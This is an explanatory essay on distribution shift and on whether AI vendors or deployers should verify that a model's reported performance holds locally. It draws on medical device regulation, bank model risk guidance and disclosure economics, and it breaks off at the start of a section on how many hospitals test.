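# When only the vendor can certify that an AI model is in-distribution: independent checks in medicine, credit and AI system cards

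## What it means to certify that a model is in-distribution

A company that builds an AI model tests it before selling it and reports the result as a number. For example, the model may find 84% of the patients who have a disease or, nine times in ten, rate a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. The number comes from one collection of cases and should hold for similar ones, but it may be far off for patients in a town with a much older population or for borrowers in a recession. Machine learning researchers call a case *in-distribution* when it comes from the same statistical population as the data used to train and test the model. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those data and the cases the model is now used on.

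The *vendor* is the organisation that builds a model and supplies it to others. The *deployer*, such as a hospital that buys a sepsis alarm or a bank that buys a credit score, runs the model on its own patients, borrowers or users. Deployers want assurance that the advertised performance figure will hold for them, and they usually get it from the vendor as an *attestation*, a formal statement that the model works for a stated range of cases. People in medicine, banking and AI policy disagree about whether the vendor's word is enough or whether the deployer or an outside auditor should check it. Much of that disagreement is about what each party is able to know.

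### Two populations

Let P be the population that the vendor's training and test data came from, and Q the population of the deployer's cases. Both consist of pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a heart tracing or a loan application, and y is an outcome, such as whether the patient is ill or the borrower defaults.

A test score is an average over a sample. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, explains that developers use this average to estimate what they want to know, the expected error over the whole population the sample came from, which here is P. The calculation does not involve Q, so applying the score to Q requires assuming that Q resembles P. The chapter warns that learning a robust classifier is impossible without any assumption about how the two relate. In its example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay exactly the same,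 so a model that was always right becomes always wrong.

"In-distribution" therefore describes a relation between two populations, not a property of the model itself. The same model can be in-distribution at one hospital and out-of-distribution at another, and it can become out-of-distribution at the first hospital when that hospital opens a new ward. Similar models at two banks may also present different risks, according to the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the US Federal Reserve and two other regulators.

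The vendor and the deployer usually each know only one of the two distributions. The vendor knows P because it gathered the data, but it rarely sees a hospital's confidential records, and many of the cases in Q have not happened yet when it runs its tests. The deployer rarely sees P. It knows Q, or at least the inputs, since the outcomes arrive later, when a borrower has repaid or a scan has come back. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology of a model they buy, because parts of the product may be proprietary.

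The textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used blood donated by university students as its healthy comparison group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, since they differed in age, hormones, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption as well as in the disease. A clinic shown only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to doubt it, but would have seen the problem at once if told where the healthy samples came from.

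A company that operates its own product is an exception to this split, because it can see both populations. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the driverless-car operator Waymo as a case. Waymo's mileage records allowed a comparison with human drivers that public crash databases cannot support. However, the operator also has an interest in the result of the comparison. Lin and colleagues don't think this invalidates such studies, but they ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

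The term "in-distribution" is also imprecise. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition of "out-of-distribution", which is that the two distributions differ, and warn that loose use of the term lets people believe they have made more progress than they have. Under a strict reading, almost no deployer would count as in-distribution, because no two hospitals have identical patients. In practice, an attestation has to mean that Q is *close enough* to P for the test results to carry over, and somebody has to decide how close that is.

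### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort shifts by what has changed in the population. P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each outcome is, and P(y|x) is the chance of an outcome given an input.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes (P(x) ≠ Q(x)), but the relationship between input and outcome stays the same (P(y|x) = Q(y|x)). The textbook's example is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

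In *label shift*, also called *prevalence shift*, an outcome becomes more or less common, but each outcome still produces the same distribution of inputs (P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x|y) = Q(x|y)). Flu, for example, causes the same fever and cough in January as in July, but it is much more common in January. The best prediction from those symptoms therefore changes, and a doctor is right to suspect flu more readily in January.

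In *concept shift*, the relationship between input and outcome changes, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). For example, Americans in different regions use different words for the same soft drink, so a translation program that has learned one region's word will get it wrong in another. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example: certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that were previously labeled bacterial pneumonia might be labeled COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

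The kind of shift to expect depends partly on what causes what. In medicine, disease causes symptoms, so prevalence shift is a natural worry. In lending, the borrower's circumstances and behaviour lead to default, so *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) lists shifts in the inputs and in the link between inputs and outcome as the ones to watch for. The common example of a shift in the link is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy.

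Real shifts are seldom this simple. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that the link between inputs and outcome stay fixed when the inputs change, because an unmeasured factor can alter both the inputs and the link. The kind of shift can't always be identified afterward either. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish a prevalence shift from a shift in the inputs. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the University of Michigan paused a widely used sepsis model's alerts after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers a changed mix of patients only as a possible cause.

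### One model, two hospitals

Prevalence shift is the easiest kind to quantify, and its effects are surprisingly large. Vendors' reports routinely use three measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients that a test flags. *Specificity* is the share of well patients that it doesn't flag. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random ill patient above a random well one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

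In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each give 1,000 patients the same test, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At one hospital 10% of the patients are ill, and at the other 2% are.

| | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms (80% of the ill) | 80 | 16 |
| Well patients | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of the well) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

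The bottom row is the *positive predictive value*. With prevalence p, it equals (sensitivity × p) divided by (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)). At the first hospital, nearly half of the alarms are real. At the second, a nurse answers about seven alarms to find one ill patient, and may reasonably start ignoring them.

Both hospitals use the same model. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same at both because sensitivity is measured only among ill patients and specificity only among well patients. The AUROC is the same for a similar reason. This assumes pure prevalence shift, in which ill patients at the two hospitals look alike to the test. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote all three figures to both hospitals, even though the alarm would be nearly useless at one of them.

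*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, includes a similar calculation. Its example is a hypothetical device that screens heart tracings for "Disease X" with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. If 20% of patients have the disease, screening 1,000 patients produces 168 true alarms and 136 false ones. This meets the hypothetical vendor's target that at least half of all alarms be true. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 42 true alarms and about 162 false ones. The device misses the target wherever prevalence is below roughly 17%.

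Disease prevalence can vary drastically between clinical sites, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, and this especially affects the calibration of models that output a probability. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients assigned a 20% risk fall ill. The article adds that differences in prevalence are easy to correct for, at least in simple linear models. Making that correction requires knowing the prevalence at both sites.

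### The three claims inside a certificate

Vendors usually state an *operating envelope*, the range of cases, settings and uses for which they say a model works, rather than promising that it works everywhere. The idea is most familiar from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Lin and colleagues argue that specifying the domain is part of the performance claim, not a qualification to add afterwards.

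Once there is an envelope, saying "this model is in-distribution for you" means making three separate claims: that the envelope has a particular boundary, that the model performs at a particular level inside it, and that your cases fall inside it.

The vendor draws the boundary, partly by decision and only partly from findings. The Disease X device, for example, is for patients over 22 and reads ten seconds of heart tracing from any of four compatible machines. Its validation study also excluded everyone with a pacemaker. The study description mentions this exclusion but the device's indications for use do not, so a clinician who read only the indications would not learn of it.

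Evidence about performance is also mostly in the vendor's hands, since it consists of test cases with known outcomes. Vendors disclose a tool's purpose and limits much more readily than this evidence. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 fact sheets that AI vendors had filled in for US local governments. Sixteen earned the top score for explaining the tool's purpose and limits, while 22 earned the lowest score on training data and 21 gave no performance results. One vendor that gave a figure reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The forms were voluntary and many were public, and the vendors interviewed cited competition and the sensitivity of the information as reasons for holding back, so a buyer might learn more in private talks. From the forms alone, though, a city often couldn't tell how well a product worked, or on whose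 data.

Fit depends on Q, so the deployer has a part in checking it. A clinic can check its patients' ages and the make of its machines. Passing that check is weaker than being in-distribution, because an envelope lists which cases are allowed and a distribution also includes how *often* each occurs. Suppose every patient at a clinic is over 79 and every tracing comes from machine D. All these cases are inside the envelope, but in the Disease X study only 19% of patients were over 79 and 23% of tracings came from machine D, so the headline figure mostly reflects other patients. The clinic needs the make-up of P to see this mismatch, and results broken down by age and machine to correct for it. Fit can also decline over time. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment, lists changes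 in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure as things that can degrade a device's performance after installation, and points out that retrospective tests and static benchmarks were not designed to predict behaviour in such changing conditions.

Splitting the certificate up like this also exposes a loophole, because whoever draws the boundary can make the performance claim true by moving it. Suppose a vendor tests a model on 10,000 patients, and it is right for 90% of the 8,000 without pacemakers and 60% of the 2,000 with them, or 84% overall. If the vendor then excludes patients with pacemakers from the envelope, it can accurately advertise 90%, even though the model hasn't improved. A heart clinic where 40% of patients have pacemakers will get 78% if nobody there reads the exclusion.

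Narrowing an envelope is often the responsible thing to do. A vendor that finds its model fails on patients with pacemakers *should* tell people not to use it on them, and since a narrower envelope means fewer customers, vendors have some reason not to narrow it too far. But narrowing means the vendor has to show good performance on fewer cases, while the deployer has to show that its own cases fit the envelope. The deployer can manage this if the exclusions are few and easy to check, but not if they are vague. When asked about poor operating conditions, one vendor in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues answered that outcomes "totally depend on the use case", which lets the vendor set the boundary later to suit itself.

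### The documents that carry the claims

For a medical device, the claims appear in its *labelling*, which in US law covers the labels on a product and any written matter that comes with it. The FDA draft recommends that the labelling of an AI device describe the sources, sites, sample size and demographics of the development data. It also recommends including measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, results by patient group, site and equipment, and all known limitations. The agency reviews labelling before a device goes on sale, so someone other than the vendor examines the stated boundary and performance. It can't review the fit at each hospital that later buys the device, and the draft's sample summary sheet has a place for instructions on local testing. These recommendations aren't binding yet. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when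 the FDA made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

A credit model comes with documentation of its purpose, design, data, tests and limits. The bank using the model needs this documentation for its *model risk management*, which is how it validates, monitors and limits its models. Under the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, which replaced a 2011 version, good development starts with a clear statement of purpose, and using a model beyond that purpose adds uncertainty and risk. Tests may include "out-of-time" tests, which use data from a different period than the data used to build the model. When a bank buys a model, sound practice includes understanding the vendor's development data and having the bank's own staff or outsiders validate the product, even though the vendor may withhold the data.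 The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI.

AI companies report on their general-purpose models in *system cards*. *Policy Cards* (2025) distinguishes these, which summarise the risks, safeguards and performance of the whole system as deployed, from older model cards, which describe a trained model's intended use, test data, performance and limits. The boundary is much harder to draw here than for a heart monitor, because users can type anything and there is no obvious counterpart to an age limit or a list of compatible machines. It can even be unclear which model is in use. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary programming access were generally not enough for an outsider to verify that the company was serving the model it had evaluated.

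## The case for leaving certification to the vendor

An AI vendor usually knows more about its model than anyone else. It chose the training data, ran the tests, has records of the versions that failed, and hears complaints from every customer. People who would leave certification to the vendor think a hospital, bank or outside auditor would spend a lot of money repeating this work and learn less.

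### One test for a thousand hospitals

The vendor's advantage is largest for rare failures. Suppose a model that reads scans makes a certain dangerous error once in 10,000 scans. A hospital that reads 2,000 scans a year would see the error about once in five years, and might put it down to bad luck. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would have about 200 cases a year to study, if the hospitals noticed the errors and reported them.

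Testing is also cheaper when one party does it for everybody. To measure sensitivity, someone has to gather patients who have the disease and confirm each diagnosis by other means. The vendor can do this once and spread the cost over all its customers. A small hospital might not have enough patients with the disease for a useful test, even if it had the money.

Another problem with outside testing is that the tester may need data or code that the vendor keeps secret. AdvaMed, the largest association of medical device makers, opposes relying on "assurance labs", outside organisations that would test health AI. According to Arnett's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*, the association objects that labs would duplicate the FDA's work, add cost, put data and intellectual property at risk, and lack knowledge of the particular device.

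Liability is another reason to leave certification to the vendor. A hospital can switch off a faulty alarm but usually can't retrain it, so making the vendor pay for failures puts the cost on the party that can prevent the next one. The American Medical Association wants the law to limit doctors' liability for AI errors and performance problems. A 2024 EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, extends liability for defective products to software and doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence.

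This argument only works if the vendor has to pay when its product causes harm. In a 2009 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for health record software that left vendors with almost no liability, even when their product had contributed to harming a patient. A hospital that signs such a contract gets the vendor's assurance without the financial risk to the vendor that is supposed to make it believable.

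### Who holds this view

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices already in use. Its questions included what should trigger a closer look at a device and how people respond when performance declines.

Device makers replied that existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, an article from a society of regulatory specialists, quotes several of their letters. AdvaMed told the FDA "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" and to use the quality systems that manufacturers already run. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed what those systems require, including collecting feedback, handling complaints and dealing with products that don't meet their specifications. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said that manufacturers already study device logs and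 complaints.

In a letter to the US health department the following February, AdvaMed (2026) cited the industry's experience, noting that the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI devices by December 2025. Those authorisations show that makers know how to get a device through review, but they provide little evidence of how the devices perform at the hospitals that buy them.

The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, also wants vendors to do most of the checking, even though hospitals bear the consequences of a bad model. In its reply to the same request, the AHA (2025) wrote that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". Its reasons were that many AI systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard for a hospital to find, and that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may lack the staff to keep measuring performance.

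Both groups want vendors to do the work, but they disagree about how much is needed. The AHA asked for new standards that would set performance metrics for vendors, thresholds for further evaluation, and a duty to tell users how the product is performing. It also suggested that manufacturers periodically revalidate some devices, depending on risk. AdvaMed wanted no new framework. Each position suits its group, since makers avoid new duties and hospitals avoid paying for tests, so their agreement about the vendor's role is weaker evidence than it looks.

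The AHA's letter also suggested that reports of device problems should record any shift between the training data and the patients served. A vendor can't identify such a shift without its customers' help, because it needs information about their patients to compare with the training data.

The argument came up again over generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October, receiving more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that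 no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, so the debate was about future products.

Business groups mostly wanted a say in the standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. The Chamber wanted tests tied to a device's intended use, which would show where it performs reliably and where it doesn't. Deployers would also benefit from a clear statement of this operating envelope. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked the agency to try existing frameworks first, but conceded that they would probably need "meaningful adaptation" for generative AI.

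The FDA has not accepted that the vendor should do everything. Its paper listed healthcare institutions, payers and standards bodies among those that might also help track performance, according to Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November 2024, RAPS reported, the agency's outside advisers debated whether responsibility lay with manufacturers or with the health systems using generative AI products. One of them, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered more than national governance.

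Generative AI also weakens the claim that the vendor knows the model best. Many generative AI devices would run on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that the device maker often has limited access to information about that model's design, training and data. A hospital that relies on the device maker would therefore also be relying on the foundation model's developer. The FDA has suggested a partial fix, in which the developer would file information with the agency confidentially. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

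Even the vendor may not be able to test such a product thoroughly. According to the FDA paper, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. The vendor may still be better placed than a hospital to try, but that doesn't make its certificate reliable.

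### How the law uses the vendor's word

Regulators already leave much of the checking to vendors, with conditions. In the United States, a device maker must run a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The FDA's rules for these systems have followed an international standard, ISO 13485, since February 2026. The maker tests its products and investigates complaints, and FDA inspectors check its procedures and records.

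This is more than taking the vendor's word, but the inspections give some reason for caution. According to RAPS, complaint handling and feedback are among the things inspectors criticize most often under the new rules. These criticisms concern one of the controls that the trade associations called sufficient, but they cover devices of all kinds, so they don't show that AI vendors are especially bad at it.

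A significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA submission. In 2022, Congress gave vendors more discretion by authorising *predetermined change control plans*. In a plan, the vendor describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the vendor can make those changes without another submission.

The heart-tracing device for "Disease X" reads tracings from four compatible machines. Its maker could plan to add a fifth and commit to a minimum sensitivity and specificity on tracings from it. Once the FDA had agreed to the plan, the maker would run the test, decide whether the device had passed, and extend the operating envelope itself. The FDA would have approved the method before seeing the result. AdvaMed wants the FDA to apply these plans flexibly, so that devices can keep up with the technology.

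The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further for some products. It sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, including most that score people's creditworthiness. For credit scoring, the vendor, which the Act calls the *provider*, does the assessment itself under a procedure called *internal control*, and no outside body has to take part. The provider verifies that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

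Medical AI generally counts as high-risk under the Act when device law already requires a check by a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. European law therefore lets vendors certify their own credit models but not most higher-risk medical software.

The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups and information about the training and test data. After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance, some of which may come from deployers.

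The Act also gives deployers duties. They must follow the instructions and monitor the system. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. So deployers still have to answer part of the question of fit, even where the vendor certifies everything else.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Under that proposal, no provider of a credit model would have to complete an internal control assessment before late 2027, so there is little experience to show whether such assessments work well.

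### Can suspicious buyers force the truth out?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that vendors will reveal what they know even if no law requires it, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They reasoned that a vendor with good news will share it, so buyers should treat silence as bad news.

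Suppose ten vendors have test scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but can't lie, and hospitals pay in proportion to the score they expect. If everyone is silent, hospitals assume the average, which is 55. Every vendor with a score of 60 or more then gains by publishing. The vendors still silent now average 30, so those with 40 and 50 publish too. The last three average 20, so the vendor with 30 publishes, and then the vendor with 20 does the same. Only the vendor with a score of 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, and hospitals can infer its score from its silence.

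Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI models, a hospital could refuse to pay for anything a vendor hadn't shown, and wouldn't need to see the training data or hire an auditor. But unravelling depends on several assumptions, and some of them fit AI models badly.

One assumption is that publishing is free. Suppose instead that a vendor loses the equivalent of c points by publishing, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all vendors below some score t stay silent, hospitals value a silent vendor at t/2, the average of that group. A vendor at t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If c is 10, every vendor scoring below 20 stays silent. For an AI vendor, the loss includes what competitors learn, one of the reasons vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues for leaving detail out of their fact sheets.

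The argument also assumes that buyers know the vendor has a result to publish. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops that assumption. Suppose a quarter of vendors haven't tested their models, and hospitals can't tell which. Vendors with scores below about 33 can stay silent and pass as untested. Half of the silent vendors are untested, with an average quality of 50, and half are hiding scores that average about 17. Hospitals would therefore expect a silent vendor's quality to be about 33, so a vendor with a score of 20 does better by keeping quiet.

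This is a serious problem for claims about distribution shift. When a rural hospital asks how a model performs on rural patients, the vendor can believably answer, "We haven't tested that." This also gives the vendor a reason not to run the test, since a bad result could leak.

Unravelling also requires buyers to agree on what counts as good news. Every buyer welcomes a high accuracy figure, but training data from young patients is good news for a university clinic and bad news for a nursing home. A vendor selling to both might prefer not to disclose the patients' ages.

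Even when the assumptions hold, people don't always behave as the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had people play a disclosure game in pairs. The sender saw a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the sender said nothing. Repeated feedback helped receivers learn, but a hospital gets much less feedback, because it may buy a given kind of model once in several years and find out slowly how well it works.

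Requiring disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the same researchers made senders report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers systematically misread them. Hospital purchasing departments are presumably more careful than people in a laboratory game. But more than half of the fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues scored gave no performance results, and cities were considering or using the products anyway.

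### Publishing enough for the deployer to compare

The main objection to vendor certification is that the vendor doesn't see the deployer's cases. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) made this point in its reply to the FDA's 2025 request, saying that an AI device may behave differently across populations, settings, workflows and infrastructure.

Defenders of the vendor's role can reply that the vendor doesn't need to see Q, because it can describe P in enough detail for the deployer to compare the two, and can do so without handing over patient records or code. The AMIA itself wants clear information about a device's intended use, training data and limitations. But it also wants monitoring after the sale and sees a role for committees at each institution.

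For some kinds of shift this works well. A hospital that knows a test's sensitivity and specificity can put in its own disease prevalence and calculate what share of alarms will be true. It can do something similar with results for separate groups of patients:

expected accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share of the deployer's patients × accuracy in that group)

With this formula, the heart clinic in the earlier pacemaker example could calculate its own figure of 78% instead of relying on the vendor's overall 84%. It would need only the vendor's accuracy figures for patients with and without pacemakers, and the share of its own patients who have one.

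The calculation assumes that the clinic's pacemaker patients resemble the vendor's and that the published groups are the ones that matter. It also can't detect concept shift. If the clinic diagnoses the disease by a different standard, the calculation will still give 78%, and only a comparison with real outcomes will show the error.

The US government has tried to make vendors publish this kind of information. In early 2024 the federal health IT office issued a rule, HTI-1, which the AMA describes as requiring developers of certified health record software to give doctors and other users certain information about the AI in their products. From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with its software had to show users 31 *source attributes*. These include uses the developer warns against, who was included in and excluded from the training data, how representative those people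 were, and how relevant the data are to the setting where the tool will run. They also include results from external validation, but a developer without any could say the information wasn't available.

That exception lets a vendor avoid the test, as in Dye's model, but at least the user can see the gap. The rule also didn't require the software developer to obtain the attributes for another company's tool unless the developer supplied that tool as part of its own product.

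In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the rule's source-attribute requirements as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5, so hospitals can't count on having this information in the long run.

Device makers are resisting similar recommendations in the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices. In its February 2026 letter, AdvaMed objected to the draft's "extensive transparency and documentation requirements" and said they would add burden without proportionate clinical benefit. AdvaMed may be right that some of the paperwork is useless to clinicians, but without results by group, the heart clinic would have only the overall figure of 84%.

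## The case for testing by the deployer

Even with the vendor's results by group, the heart clinic can't detect concept shift without its own patients' outcomes. Only the clinic has those outcomes, which is the main reason to have deployers test.

### Why one good test isn't enough

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a 2023 article in *BMC Medicine* by the statistician Ben Van Calster and colleagues, gives three reasons for the claim in its title. Patients differ between places, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. A model's performance therefore varies from site to site, and a good result at one outside hospital is only one sample from that range. If a model's AUROC runs from 0.65 to 0.85 across hospitals, a vendor that tests at one of them and honestly reports 0.82 has told the next hospital little about how well the model will work there.

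Alexey Youssef and colleagues went further in *Nature Medicine* the same year. They proposed replacing external validation with *recurring local validation*, in which each site tests a model before using it and keeps testing it while it is in use. A hospital needs to know whether a model works at its own site, which external validation doesn't show. Van Calster and colleagues, by contrast, wanted more and better external studies. Their position seems more practical for a hospital choosing among ten products, since it can't try all ten and needs a way to make a shortlist.

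A local test can begin without risk to patients. The hospital runs the model on live cases, hides the output from staff, and compares it with the outcomes once they are known. If the results are good enough, the hospital sets a threshold that keeps the number of alarms manageable for its nurses and switches the alarms on.

Testing gets harder once the model is in use, because staff act on its alarms. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. In a silent test, where staff don't see the alarms, 40 of the 100 turn out to be true. In live use, doctors treat those patients early and prevent 25 of the 40 illnesses, so the records show only 15 true alarms. The model looks much less accurate because it helped doctors prevent illness. A hospital that keeps testing has to allow for this, for instance by counting early treatments as well as illnesses.

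### How a bank tests a model

Banks have the most developed version of deployer testing, which covers models they buy, such as one that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described this testing in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its April 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, keeps the main steps.

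The bank first needs what regulators call *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis of the model by objective experts who can get things changed. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, these experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to be heard. That excludes a loan officer whose bonus depends on approving loans, and a junior statistician whom nobody has to listen to.

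The reviewers then examine the model's *conceptual soundness*, which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. They might learn that the vendor built the model on data from salaried workers in a period of low unemployment, while the bank lends mostly to seasonal farm workers. If the vendor won't reveal the design, the reviewers can compare the model's scores with another model's and investigate the borrowers the two score differently.

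*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. The bank can do some of this before buying by running the model on old loans. Suppose the model gave 1,000 past borrowers a 4% risk each, so about 40 should have defaulted, but 70 did. If defaults were independent, chance alone would seldom push the number above about 52. But defaults cluster in bad years, so the reviewers would also check whether those loans came from a recession.

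The last step is *monitoring*, which means repeating these checks as the bank's products, customers and market conditions change. Monitoring is slow for this model because the bank has to wait a year to learn whether a new borrower defaults. In the meantime, the bank can watch for changes in its applicants, such as a sudden rise in the share who are self-employed.

A bank that finds a problem can often fix part of it without the vendor. Here it could multiply the predicted risks by 1.75, which raises 4% to the observed default rate of 7%. Rescaling can't help if the model ranks borrowers badly, giving those who default no higher predicted risks than those who repay. The bank then needs the vendor to rebuild the model, or a different model.

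### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, told banks to require evidence from vendors about a product's design and intended use, test results showing that it worked, and a clear account of its limitations. Banks were also to expect vendors to keep monitoring their models and to share the results. A bank still had to validate its own use of the product, find out how well the vendor's development data represented its own situation, and analyse the product's performance using its own outcomes. Because a bank might not see all of the code, the guidance suggested relying more on benchmarking and on *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes.

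SR 26-2 keeps the earlier expectations for banks but drops most of those for vendors. It still calls for banks to have purchased models validated, "either by internal or outside parties", even when the vendor withholds its code or data, and to check that the models stay accurate and fit for purpose. But it no longer lists what a bank should demand from the vendor, so a bank has a weaker basis for telling a reluctant vendor that federal guidance expects it to ask for test results.

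The new guidance is looser in other ways too. SR 11-7 (2011) called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 (2026) lets the timing depend on the model and its use. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally not supposed to have built or used the model, but under SR 26-2 the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff.

Regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The same April bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, describes the change as a move from fighting the risk of bad models to recognising the risk of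 not using models at all.

The bank still bears the losses when a purchased model fails. Using a vendor's product "does not outsource model risk", as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor puts it. Banks therefore have a reason to test purchased models even if regulators don't require it. That reason is weaker when borrowers bear the harm, as when a model wrongly turns down people who would have repaid.

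SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI, which takes actions on its own, because both are changing quickly. In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to banks' use of AI, including both kinds.

In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had begun raising AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2.

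On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. Its sixteen components include testing, vendor risk and independent challenge, and it suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more damage. But the law firm Morrison Foerster says in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The firm adds that banks may find some model risk principles instructive, and may adapt how often and how independently they test when they rely on a vendor's continuously updated model. So a bank that buys a generative model to read loan applications has suggestions for testing it but no federal standard to meet.

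### How many hospitals test

The American Hospital Association has objected that some hospitals lack the staff for this work. The best evidence on what hospitals do comes from the association's own annual survey. It asks the person who knows most about each hospital's information technology to fill in the survey.

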